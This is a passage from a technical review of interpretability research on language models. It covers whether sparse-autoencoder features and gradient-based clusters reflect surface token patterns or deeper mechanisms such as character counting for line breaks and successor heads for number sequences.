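In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found evidence of both. Some short sequences were more than a million times as common as others in the web text they examined. They compared the activation at the end of a prompt with the activation that each token in the vocabulary produces on its own. Across the models and layers they tested, the closest match was the prompt's own last token, or a near-identical one, more than 20 per cent of the time. In all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the activation. As the formula predicts, the SAEs reproduced common tokens more accurately than rare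 ones, and used fewer features to do so.

Token-level features appeared in early work on SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted features from a one-layer transformer. Many were what they called token-in-context features, which respond to a particular token in a particular kind of text, such as "the" in mathematical writing. The term describes what activates the feature, not a single prediction problem. In such a small model, the activations feed almost directly into the output scores, so each feature also adjusts the predictions in a fixed way. A feature that seems to recognise only an input token may therefore also help to predict the next one. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematics can raise the scores of the nouns that usually follow it there.

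### Storing the token's identity separately

Dooms and Wilhelm studied a widely used set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They gave the model each token in its vocabulary, preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and recorded which features responded. They estimated that 35 to 45 per cent of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70 per cent reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, 76 per cent of features responded to at least one token without any context. They inspected the first 21 features of that layer and judged more than half to be uninteresting reconstructions, including features for "Pier", "told" and "recipe".

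They then added a lookup table to the SAE, with one vector for every token in the vocabulary:

â = W_dec f + b + (vector for the last token read)

Each vector starts as the activation that its token produces alone, and training then adjusts it. The table supplies a basic reconstruction of the token, so the features only have to represent what the context adds. In the example above, a feature for "the" would no longer reduce the error, because the table would already have removed that component's error, and the dictionary could use its place for another feature.

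The modified SAEs reached the same accuracy with about 25 per cent fewer active features. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, the researchers replaced the activations in layer 12 with an SAE's reconstructions. The model's loss rose by 7.6 per cent with an ordinary SAE and by 4.5 per cent with one that had a lookup table, though the researchers had trained both only briefly.

Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean more interesting features, so they also scored 20 features from each of several SAEs for consistency and complexity, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Both scales run from 1 to 5, with consistency going from no discernible pattern to no exceptions, and complexity from a single token to deep meaning.

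| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Top-k | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Earlier public SAE | 4.1 | 2.5 |

Top-k SAEs keep only the k strongest features for each token. Dooms and Wilhelm call these scores preliminary because 20 features is a small sample. A mechanical test supported the same conclusion. For each feature, they took the passage that activated it most and found the shortest ending that still activated it. More features needed at least three tokens when the SAE had a lookup table.

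The features that replaced single-token ones were often still surface-level patterns. Examples from one SAE with a lookup table include a comma inside brackets, the colon in a time of day, and a number after "out of". Only one of the first 25 or so features followed a theme through a passage, which was the plots of films. The researchers also picked out a feature for hazards, which responded to words such as "injury", "fumes" and "damage". The table had removed patterns that depend on one token, but patterns that depend on two or three neighbouring tokens are also common and easy to encode.

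### Features without a trained model

Some token-level features appear even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of the same models:

- In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original.
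- Another version kept the trained embeddings and unembeddings, and randomised everything else.
- They also used the original Pythia models as they were before the first training step.
- As a control, they kept the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the model couldn't recognise two occurrences of "the" as the same word.

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A large language model wrote an explanation of each feature from passages that activated it. It was then given passages with marked tokens and used the explanation to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. The trained and randomised models had similar scores, well separated from those of the control. Someone relying on these scores could therefore conclude that an SAE had found something the model learned, even if the model had learned nothing.

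One feature, from layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, responds to "trainers". The examples that activate it most strongly are about tennis coaches, sports shoes and equipment for practising tasks. Distinguishing these meanings would be useful to a trained model, but the feature is consistent and easy to explain because the token is always the same.

A random network can produce such features because it sends each token through the same weights every time. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the sum has the same few terms, so an SAE can still find them. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments with a small random network that such steps may even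 make activations sparser. The results for the control fit this explanation, since a token without a consistent embedding has no consistent direction for an SAE to find.

The trained models did produce a different kind of feature. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has zero entropy. Entropy tended to be low in randomised models and did not rise with depth, but in trained models it rose from layer to layer. Only the trained version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had reliable explanations.

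An easily explained cluster built around one token is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything, while a coherent cluster of varied tokens is much better evidence. The paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The current version claims more narrowly that average explanation scores don't distinguish trained models from randomly initialized ones, and it explicitly doesn't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

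The clustering experiment on Qwen had no control of this kind. Randomising all the weights might well leave a cluster of "org" tokens intact, but it would probably remove a division between objects and spaces, because random embeddings would not systematically place "kitchen" near "street". Randomising everything except the trained embeddings would be a harder test for that division, since those embeddings may already place related words near each other.

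### Rewarding features that last

An ordinary SAE is trained on shuffled activations, without information about which tokens were neighbours. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this biases it towards local patterns. The subject of a passage usually stays the same from one token to the next, whereas parts of speech and punctuation change often. The researchers therefore changed the training objective to reward features that persist across neighbouring tokens.

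They divide the dictionary into high-level features, which make up a fifth of it, and low-level features. The high-level features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and the low-level ones fill in what is missing. This part resembles an existing design, the Matryoshka SAE. The new part is a contrastive term that applies only to the high-level features. Let z be their strengths at one token, z′ their strengths at the token before it, and z′_j the strengths at the corresponding token in passage j of the training batch:

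contrastive loss = −log [exp(cos(z, z′)) / Σ_j exp(cos(z, z′_j))]

The sum includes the token's own passage. (The full objective adds a second term with the two tokens' roles swapped.) In a batch of two passages, if the cosine is 0.9 within the token's own passage and 0.1 with the other, the loss is 0.37. If both cosines are 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. The SAE therefore can't achieve a low loss by keeping the same features active in every text.

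Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and looked at which features were active in a text made of four unrelated pieces: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The eight most active features mostly switched on and off at the boundaries between pieces. Their automatic labels included "math concepts" and "historical literature and academic writing". In a similar test, the features of an ordinary Matryoshka SAE fluctuated from token to token and didn't separate the pieces. A few features of the new SAEs stayed active into the next, unrelated piece, which may mean that the model retains traces of earlier text.

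They also trained simple classifiers on the features to predict a token's part of speech, which exam question it came from, and the exam's subject. The new SAEs did significantly better than standard ones on the subject and the question, with little or no loss on parts of speech.

Altering the design made the losses clearer. The table gives the change in performance, relative to the normal version, of classifiers using five features at a time in Pythia-160M.

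| Change | Exam subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Only penalise changes between neighbours, with no contrast to other passages | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

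Greater persistence, or more room for persistent features, makes it easier to recognise the question and harder to recognise the part of speech. Other losses were small. The normal version reproduced 94 per cent of the variation in Pythia's activations, compared with 95 per cent for the standard SAEs. On Gemma, it matched the Matryoshka SAE at 75 per cent.

The method also didn't make features more persistent overall. In Pythia, a measure of how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens was 0.09 for the high-level features, compared with 0.12 for the Matryoshka SAE. It was higher for the low-level features (0.17 compared with 0.13) and unchanged for the whole dictionary (0.12). The dictionary still contained the local patterns, but in a separate part.

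This is one of the clearest cases in which changing only the method produces a different kind of feature. The models were the same, and their activations already contained information about the subject of the text, but the ordinary objective made that information harder to access. This is evidence that language models represent more than surface-level features.

But most of the features that appeared describe a text's subject rather than the model's abilities. Recognising which exam question a token came from is closer to remembering a document than to having a skill. A skill may also matter at only one or two positions. A feature for adding numbers might be active only just before the answer, and this objective would then push it into the low-level part of the dictionary, along with the bracket features. Features can also be meaningful without persisting from token to token. *Turn-Averaged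 SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) points out that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions across a text.

### Layer, size and selection

SAEs trained on larger models have produced features that simple token rules can't describe. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some features responded to the same subject in several languages, and others to abstract properties such as errors in code. A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both English and Japanese can't be a response to a shared token, though it isn't a translation skill either. These features could differ from the "Pier" feature because of the layer, the size of the model, the size of the dictionary or the choice of examples.

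The layer studied accounts for some of this. Templeton and colleagues worked in the middle of the model, where token identity should matter less than at the start. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features dominated by one complete word, and 91 per cent of those they found in GPT-2 small were in its first layer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that features active on a large share of tokens mostly reflect the text's structure in early layers, its meaning in middle layers, and the model's upcoming output in the final layers.

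However, a feature's depth does not reliably indicate whether it tracks surface-level token patterns. Dooms and Wilhelm found many token-level features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, well past the middle of the model. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selects the layer whose state matters most to each prediction. Most of its features for families of related words came from shallow layers, but 34.8 per cent came from deep ones.

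The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Cho and colleagues compared SAEs from the same family on two models with the same tokenizer, and the share of single-word features fell from 0.47 per cent in Gemma-2-2B to 0.14 per cent in Gemma-2-9B. Both dictionaries had 16,384 features per layer, but activations have 2,304 dimensions in the smaller model and 3,584 in the larger one, so the larger model's dictionary had to represent more dimensions with the same number of features. Both dictionaries are also much smaller than Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so most tokens could not have had their own feature.

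A larger dictionary can produce narrower features. Dooms and Wilhelm found that individual features responded to fewer tokens as the dictionary grew, and Cho and colleagues found more single-word features in wider SAEs. By the formula for savings, a larger dictionary has room for features of rare words as well as rare abstract ideas.

The number of token-level features also depends heavily on how they are defined. Cho and colleagues found only 364 across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, because they required a complete word to clearly dominate a feature's strongest activations. With lower thresholds and parts of words included, the count was 7,171. Dooms and Wilhelm's much higher estimate is compatible with both counts, because it includes features that reconstruct common tokens even if they also respond to others.

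Cho and colleagues found that removing a single-word feature significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested, so these features are not just artifacts of SAE training. The effect varied by SAE family. In one family, the word returned to within twice its original rank after 96 to 98 per cent of removals, whereas features in the other two families were harder to replace. The researchers suspect that differences in how the SAEs were trained explain this, and warn against assuming that a feature plays the same role in every SAE.

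Selecting examples can make large dictionaries look more abstract than they are. If only 1 per cent of 34 million features were abstract, researchers would still have 340,000 examples to choose from. Half of the susceptibility clusters that Gordon and colleagues found match an SAE feature, but this agreement doesn't remove the problem, because both methods can also pick out punctuation.

A random sample with a fixed rule for what counts as surface-level would be more informative. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses such a rule in a census of 1,000 features. A judge sees ten typical strong activations of each feature without knowing which kind of SAE it came from. The feature counts as abstract only if a single concept or function best explains at least six of the ten and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, is enough to explain the feature. Running this census on a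 small and a large model, at the same relative depth and with dictionaries sized in proportion to their activations, would show whether larger models yield a greater share of abstract features.

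## What lies behind a cluster of brackets, line breaks or numbers

A surface description can fit every prediction in a cluster without explaining how the model made any of them. When the model predicts a line break, it may have learned that one usually follows a closing brace, or it may have tracked how many characters were already on the line. Clusters offer some evidence about this, because they show which predictions the model responds to similarly. Stronger evidence comes from studies that trace the mechanism behind one kind of prediction.

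### Token identity and role

Gordon and colleagues clustered tokens by susceptibility in Pythia-14M, a smaller model than the one QDG used. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained weights, favouring versions that kept the average loss low. For each token in context and each component of the model, they estimated

susceptibility = −Cov(change in average loss due to the component, loss on the token − average loss)

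The components are mainly attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier positions to the current one. The formula approximates the component's response to a little extra weight on that token. Each of the 780,000 tokens gets a signature of 32 numbers, one for each component.

The formula for susceptibilities includes the loss on the target token, and for small changes in the weights, the per-token gradient determines how that loss changes. A shared target token can therefore influence clusters based on susceptibilities too, and Gordon and colleagues note that their method is related to QDG. This makes clusters informative when they separate different uses of one token or group different tokens together.

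The algorithm links each token to its 45 nearest neighbours and looks for groups of tokens with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Unlike QDG, it can leave tokens out. It found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, so about 36 per cent of the sample belongs to no cluster. A language model wrote the labels and the researchers reviewed them. They also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters. In 11 of the 12, at least three quarters of the members checked fitted the label.

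| Target tokens | Where they fall |
|---|---|
| `*` | separate clusters for multiplication and for emphasis in formatted text |
| `(` | separate clusters for function arguments and for multiple-choice options |
| `/` | separate clusters for fractions, dates and file paths |
| `00` | separate clusters for times of day and for hexadecimal code |
| h, u, y, o, w | one cluster of variables after a multiplication sign |
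| will, must, should, would | one cluster of verbs after a subject |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | one cluster of exponents |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that susceptibilities reflect what a token does as well as which token it is. The table supports this, but most of these roles are surface-level patterns. The variables all follow `*` and the exponents all follow `**`, so sorting by the previous token would also have grouped them. The multiplication signs come mostly from program-generated mathematics questions, where an asterisk is unlikely to mark emphasis, so the type of document alone could separate multiplication from emphasis.

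Token identity still matters. The full list has one cluster for the variables s and t after a multiplication sign, another for z, and a third for h, u, y, o and w. If the clusters depended only on a token's role, all eight letters would be in the same one.

Quotation marks are a better test, because the same mark can open or close a quotation within the same kind of prose. Opening and closing marks fell into different clusters, and one of the closing clusters contained several forms of the mark. (The tokenizer may account for part of this, since it can join an opening mark to the space before it.)

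Gordon and colleagues then changed one step of the method, adding random noise of equal size in every direction to the weights instead of favouring versions with a low loss. With the same model and tokens, they found 288 clusters instead of 510. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate clusters, and the target tokens in the average cluster were less varied, with an entropy of 0.94 compared with 1.23. How closely clusters follow token identity therefore depends partly on how researchers measure the model's response.

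### A pattern in the text and a response in the model

Gordon and colleagues also propose a theory of why the clusters form. It starts with a hypothetical table that has a column for every possible context and a row for every possible next token. Each cell holds the true probability of that token following that context. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, breaks the table into simpler patterns, which they call modes.

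In a small example, some contexts that end in a full stop always continue with a capitalised word, others always continue with a line break, and others can continue either way. The decomposition gives two modes, a weighted average of the two continuations and a contrast between them. A context that can continue either way has no weight in the contrast.

They show that a token's susceptibility is a sum over modes (strictly, over pairs of a context pattern and a continuation pattern):

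susceptibility = Σ (how strongly the mode explains the token) × (the model's response to the mode) − a constant

The first factor depends only on the text, and the second depends on the model. Two tokens will have similar signatures if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, or if the model doesn't respond to the difference between them. On this account, a cluster of line breaks requires both a pattern in the text and a model that has learned to respond to it.

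Nobody can compute the modes of real text directly, because that would require the true probability of every continuation. The theory therefore offers a possible explanation for each cluster but does not test that explanation. It also gives little information about mechanisms, since a strong response to a mode could come from a memorised pair of words or from a long calculation.

### Other methods and larger models

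About half of the clusters, 259 of 510, had a matching SAE feature. Gordon and colleagues used SAEs for Pythia-70M because none were available for the smaller model. They counted a match if, in at least 80 per cent of the examples sampled from the cluster, the feature's activation on the target token was in the top tenth of its activations in the surrounding text. Most matched features rarely met this condition in other clusters.

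The comparison uses the activation after the model has received the target token. A feature that only recognises the word "and" could therefore match any cluster in which "and" is the target, and one feature does match four such clusters. The match rate shows that both methods pick up related regularities, but it is weak evidence that either has found the mechanism behind a prediction. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, because several features are usually active on one token while each token belongs to at most one cluster.

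To see whether the clusters persist in larger models, they computed signatures for the same tokens in five more Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured each cluster's conductance, the share of its link strength that goes to tokens outside it. Random sets of tokens had a conductance of about 1, and the clusters from Pythia-14M stayed well below that in every larger model. But random sets are an easy comparison, and sets of tokens that share a target would have shown how much of the persistence comes from the target token alone.

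Clustering the larger models afresh produced fewer clusters:

| Parameters in the model | Clusters found | Length of each signature |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 510 | 32 numbers |
| 31 million | 358 | 56 numbers |
| 70 million | 254 | 56 numbers |
| 160 million | 311 | 158 numbers |
| 410 million | 241 | 410 numbers |
| 1.4 billion | 249 | 410 numbers |

Gordon and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the drop. Larger models' weights are harder to sample, distances between longer signatures are noisier, and larger models respond to more patterns, which may blur the boundaries between clusters. The first two are plausible because the number of weight samples stayed the same while the models grew a hundredfold. The drop is therefore poor evidence that larger models have fewer distinct skills.

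Most of the patterns in the larger models had already appeared in the smallest one. Clusters for translation or reasoning did not emerge with scale, but the same measurement problems could have hidden them.

### Line breaks: counting characters

QDG found a cluster of line breaks in fixed-width text, but it was unclear whether the other line breaks in the sample fell outside it. The susceptibility clusters, which are based on a different signature, allow that check. One consists of line breaks in wrapped legal documents, while separate clusters contain line breaks after sentences, after closing braces in code and after answers to mathematics questions. The line breaks in wrapped text are therefore separate from at least some others, but this could be simply because they come from legal documents.

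Gurnee and colleagues, who cite the QDG cluster, traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. The input doesn't include the line width or the number of characters in each token, so the model has to derive both.

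The model starts from the token embeddings, which contain information about each token's length. Five attention heads in the first layer then estimate how many characters are on the line so far. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the last line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. An average token has about four characters, so until the switch, this head's output corresponds to a count of about 16. The heads also correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual.

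Because the heads switch at different points, their combined output tracks the count more closely than any single head's output does. The five heads alone predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model stores the count along a twisting curve rather than as a single quantity that grows along a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in its average activations for counts from 1 to 150. Each feature covers a stretch of this curve. In the passage that ends with "also called", where the count is 42, one active feature covers counts of about 35 to 55 and another covers 45 to 65.

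The model stores the line width at the line breaks and represents it with a similar curve. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads compare the count with the width by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. This wouldn't work if both quantities lay along straight lines, because the head could then only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without a peak near the boundary.

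A single boundary head can't measure the remaining space, because its output is similar for 5 and 17 characters remaining, for example. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish such cases.

Finally, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the word it predicts next. If the word won't fit, as with "aluminum" after "also called", features late in the model make a line break more likely and the word less likely.

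Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the model. When they removed the dimensions that represent the count, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" passage with the average representation of another count, they could switch the prediction between the word and a line break. Changing the representation of the remaining space had a similar effect.

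They also used the mechanism to mislead the model. In records of code changes, "@@" can mark where to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few very disruptive ones mostly resembled code or delimiters.

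Reading examples would probably not have revealed any of this. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and understood the differences only after testing the features on text with controlled line widths. A person who reads 25 members of a cluster and labels it "line breaks" faces the same difficulty.

The study doesn't show that the small Pythia model behind the QDG cluster counts in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues report that even tiny models can break lines correctly with enough context, but a small model might use a cruder method, such as counting tokens since the last break. At about four characters per token, a 50-character line holds about 12 tokens, so that method would often come close. But the model would still have to keep track of the whole line, which a rule based on the last word or two can't do.

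### Brackets: what closing one requires

The susceptibility clusters include closing brackets after function arguments, citations and the letters of multiple-choice options. These share a target token, but predicting it doesn't require the same information each time. After "(a" in a list of options, the last two tokens are enough to predict the closing bracket. In a long parenthetical remark, the opening bracket may be 40 words back, and the prediction also depends on whether the remark is complete.

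Nested brackets are harder still. After "f(g(x" in a line of code, one closing bracket leaves another open. A rule that uses only the last few tokens will fail if the unclosed bracket is further back. An attention head that matched brackets would have to attend to an unclosed opening bracket, skipping any already closed, and pass its type forward so that the model could predict the right round, square or curly bracket.

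The small quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found does the simplest part of this. It finds the opening mark and copies its type. Quotation marks in that task don't nest, so the circuit doesn't need to track depth. Their model was weight-sparse, and an ordinary model may do the same job differently.

Gordon and colleagues also found clusters for HTML, the language of web pages. HTML often encloses text between an opening tag, such as `<b>`, and a matching closing tag, `</b>`. One cluster contains the names inside closing tags, including "a", "b", "td" and "ul". The right name depends on a tag that opened earlier, sometimes much earlier, and other tags may have opened and closed in between.

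This cluster seems to reflect real matching between closing and opening tags, but the evidence is incomplete. The sample had no limit on the loss, so the cluster can include tokens the model predicted badly. The model might respond to all these tokens alike because each follows `</`, rather than because it matches the name to the opening tag. A direct test would change only the opening tag, for example from `<b>` to `<a>`, and check whether the predicted closing name changes too. The same test would work for brackets, by replacing a distant round bracket with a square one and leaving the nearby text unchanged.

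### Numbers: successor heads

The number sequences that QDG grouped together also have a known mechanism behind them. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, identified attention heads that turn an item in an ordered series into the next item, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They tested eight kinds of series, including numbers, number words, months, days and letters. To isolate what a head does with a token, they passed the token through the embedding and the first MLP layer, then through the head's output matrix, and converted the result into scores for every token in the vocabulary:

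scores = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E(token))

Here W_E is the embedding, MLP₀ the first MLP layer, W_OV the matrix that determines what the head writes, and W_U the unembedding. They count a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens tested, the correct next item scores higher than every other item in its series. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters.

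Gould and colleagues found that the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B has more structure than a lookup table, which could also pass this test by storing a separate answer for each token. They used an SAE to look for features that the head depends on, and identified ten that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "February", "second" and "twelve". A simple classifier trained to read the last digit from numerals was also right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other series.

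Editing these features sometimes changed the head's answer. For example, subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 changed the answer to "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. Edits to a smaller digit worked much worse, partly because the head is biased towards numbers above the one in its input. Editing the digit features also failed for days and letters. The head therefore uses a partly shared representation of order, but the ten features don't fully explain it.

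The test also assumes that the head attends to the right token. In real text, finding that token can be the harder part. In one of the cases where the head mattered most, an article had cited its second source as "[@B2]", and a sentence later the model had to predict "3" after "[@B". The formula explains how the head gets from 2 to 3, but not how it finds the earlier citation.

To see what the head does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues replaced its output with its average on 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile. Succession accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to copy earlier tokens, to predict numbers that were larger than an earlier number but not next in order, and to form acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". A further 28.7 per cent of the reduction fitted none of these categories. Predictions that look unrelated,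 such as a number in a list and an acronym in brackets, can therefore depend on the same head.

The circuit Marks and colleagues found for number sequences also combined two mechanisms, one that represents order abstractly and one close to copying, so a single cluster of numbers can involve both.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) raises some doubt about whether models share one mechanism for incrementing. Xu tested three models with about a billion active parameters on 118 sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. All three gave the right next item 76 to 81 per cent of the time. Xu then disabled the five heads in each model that seemed most likely to be successor heads and, for comparison, five random heads from the same layers, repeating this ten times.

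| Model | Change with candidate heads disabled (points) | Average change with random heads disabled (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21 |

When Xu disabled a different group of heads, those that attend mainly to the previous token, accuracy fell by 58 points in OLMoE and 28 points in Pythia. The models may therefore rely on different heads for the same surface-level task.

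This is weak evidence against successor heads. Xu chose the candidates by where they attend, but Gould and colleagues define successor heads by what they output, so the five may not have included a true successor head. The random comparisons also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points in Pythia. The OLMo candidates were all in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage.

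### Computation or lookup

The clusters most likely to reflect simple lookup are those that Gordon and colleagues label as bigrams or fixed phrases. In these, nearly every member has the same target token after the same preceding words, such as "States" after "United", "on" after "based" or "you" after "Thank". Gordon and colleagues suggest that the model may process such sequences as single units. Fewer than one in ten of the 510 clusters carry this label.

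Even these phrases may not be pure lookup. "United" can precede "Kingdom" or "Nations", so the earlier text may help the model predict the next word. "States" after "United" also forms two clusters, one associated with legal and encyclopedic writing, which suggests that the wider context affects how the model responds.

The table compares what a few kinds of cluster require with what researchers have found about the mechanism.

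| Cluster | Are the last few tokens enough? | Evidence about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| "States" after "United" | usually | lookup would suffice |
| closing bracket after "(a" | yes | lookup would suffice |
| name in an HTML closing tag | no | a cluster, but no traced mechanism |
| line break in fixed-width text | no | character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| next number in a series | only if the last number is nearby | successor heads in several model families |

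A simple experiment could sort many more clusters in this way. A researcher would keep the last two or three tokens before each prediction, replace everything earlier with unrelated text of the same length, and measure how far the probability of the target token falls. The probability would probably change little for "States" but fall sharply for the line break after "also called". A large fall would rule out a lookup based on those last tokens alone. A small fall would be less informative, because it would show only that such a lookup is sufficient, and the model might still have used a more elaborate mechanism on the original text.

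One objection is that line breaks, quotation marks and number sequences are a selected sample. Gurnee and colleagues chose a behaviour that the model performs reliably, expecting its mechanism to be clearer. Gould and colleagues did their most detailed analysis on the strongest successor head in one model. Line breaks and number sequences were also the two clusters that Michaud and colleagues chose to display in 2023. Researchers are less likely to write a long paper about a behaviour with a messy or trivial mechanism.

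The objection is correct that a few chosen cases can't show what share of surface-level clusters has a calculation behind it. But one counterexample is enough to show that a surface label doesn't imply a shallow mechanism. In fixed-width text, "the next token is a line break" accurately describes what the model predicts, yet in at least one model that prediction depends on counting characters, comparing two lengths and anticipating the next word.

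To estimate how common such cases are, the researchers would have to choose clusters at random and apply the same test to each. A sample of 50 of the 510 clusters would give a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points. The researchers would also have to decide whether to estimate the share of clusters or the share of predictions. The two could be very different, because cluster sizes vary widely: one cluster of prepositions has 7,071 members and one of dashes has 60.

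## Clustering whole documents instead of single tokens

The surface-level clusters may come partly from clustering single tokens, since a closing bracket takes up one token but a translation or a calculation usually takes up many. Several studies have instead computed one gradient for each document and grouped the documents, and their groups look much more like tasks. In a sample of 5,000 documents, Rosser found groups for trivia questions, grammar editing and arithmetic. Using whole documents may explain the difference, but these studies also changed the text, the model and much of the method.

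### What averaging cancels

The loss on a document is the average of the losses on its tokens, so the document's gradient is the average of the per-token gradients. Suppose a model is translating from French, and each token's gradient has two components at right angles. One has strength 1 and is the same for every translated token. The other has strength 3, depends on the target token and its competitors, and points in a new direction for every word. The cosine between two tokens' gradients is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so a clustering algorithm would be unlikely to group them.

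If we average four of these gradients, the shared component still has strength 1. The four word components shrink to 0.75 each, and because they are at right angles, their combined length is only 1.5. For two documents of n tokens each, with a shared component s, a word component t and no target token in common,

cosine = s² / (s² + t²/n)

| Tokens in each document | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
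| 4 | 0.31 |
| 25 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

These invented figures show how averaging could reveal a task that spreads over many target tokens, which clustering single tokens tends to miss. But averaging cancels only what varies within a document. If a fifth of the tokens in a 100-token list are line breaks, their components all point the same way and add up to 0.6. Two lists written for unrelated tasks would then have a cosine of about 0.25 just because of their layout.

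The effect of shared wording can persist even when the average covers far more text. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares 12 artificially constructed training mixtures. Repeated text and overlapping vocabulary, mostly shared pairs of words, explained 77 per cent of the variation in a measure of gradient alignment. Twelve mixtures is a small sample for such an analysis, and the paper limits the result to its own experiment.

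Confident predictions have small gradients, so without QDG's filter and normalization they contribute little to a document's average gradient. Moving from tokens to documents therefore also shifts weight from predictable tokens, such as closing brackets, to uncertain ones.

### Five hundred gradient atoms

Rosser took a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 that already followed instructions and fine-tuned it on 5,000 instruction-reply pairs. The pairs covered a general mix of tasks, including arithmetic, grammar correction, classification, code and creative writing. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, in this case 2.2 million. Each document's signature was its gradient for the added parameters, compressed to 6,800 numbers, corrected for directions in which the loss is especially sensitive, and scaled to length 1.

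Sparse dictionary learning then approximated each signature as a sum of a few directions, called atoms:

signature of document i ≈ Σ_j α_ij d_j

Here d_j is atom j, and α_ij is the amount of that atom in document i. As in an SAE, a penalty keeps most of these amounts at zero. Unlike QDG, this method lets an item belong to several groups, so a document could have one atom for arithmetic and another for numbered lists.

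Rosser set the number of atoms to 500 and scored each one for coherence, the average cosine similarity between the full gradients of the 20 documents that used it most. Forty-three atoms scored above 0.1, and five of those scored above 0.5. Rosser describes most of the other 457 as noise or overly broad mixtures. The labels come from reading the top 20 documents for each of the 50 most coherent atoms.

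| Rank | Label | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trivia with one-word or numeric answers | 0.725 |
| 2 | grammar and sentence editing | 0.672 |
| 3 | yes/no and true/false answers | 0.647 |
| 4 | simple arithmetic | 0.643 |
| 5 | sorting into several categories | 0.614 |
| 8 | multi-step arithmetic and unit conversion | 0.395 |
| 9 | code, translation and set operations | 0.298 |
| 23 | essays and paragraphs | 0.154 |
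| 41 | bulleted lists | 0.103 |

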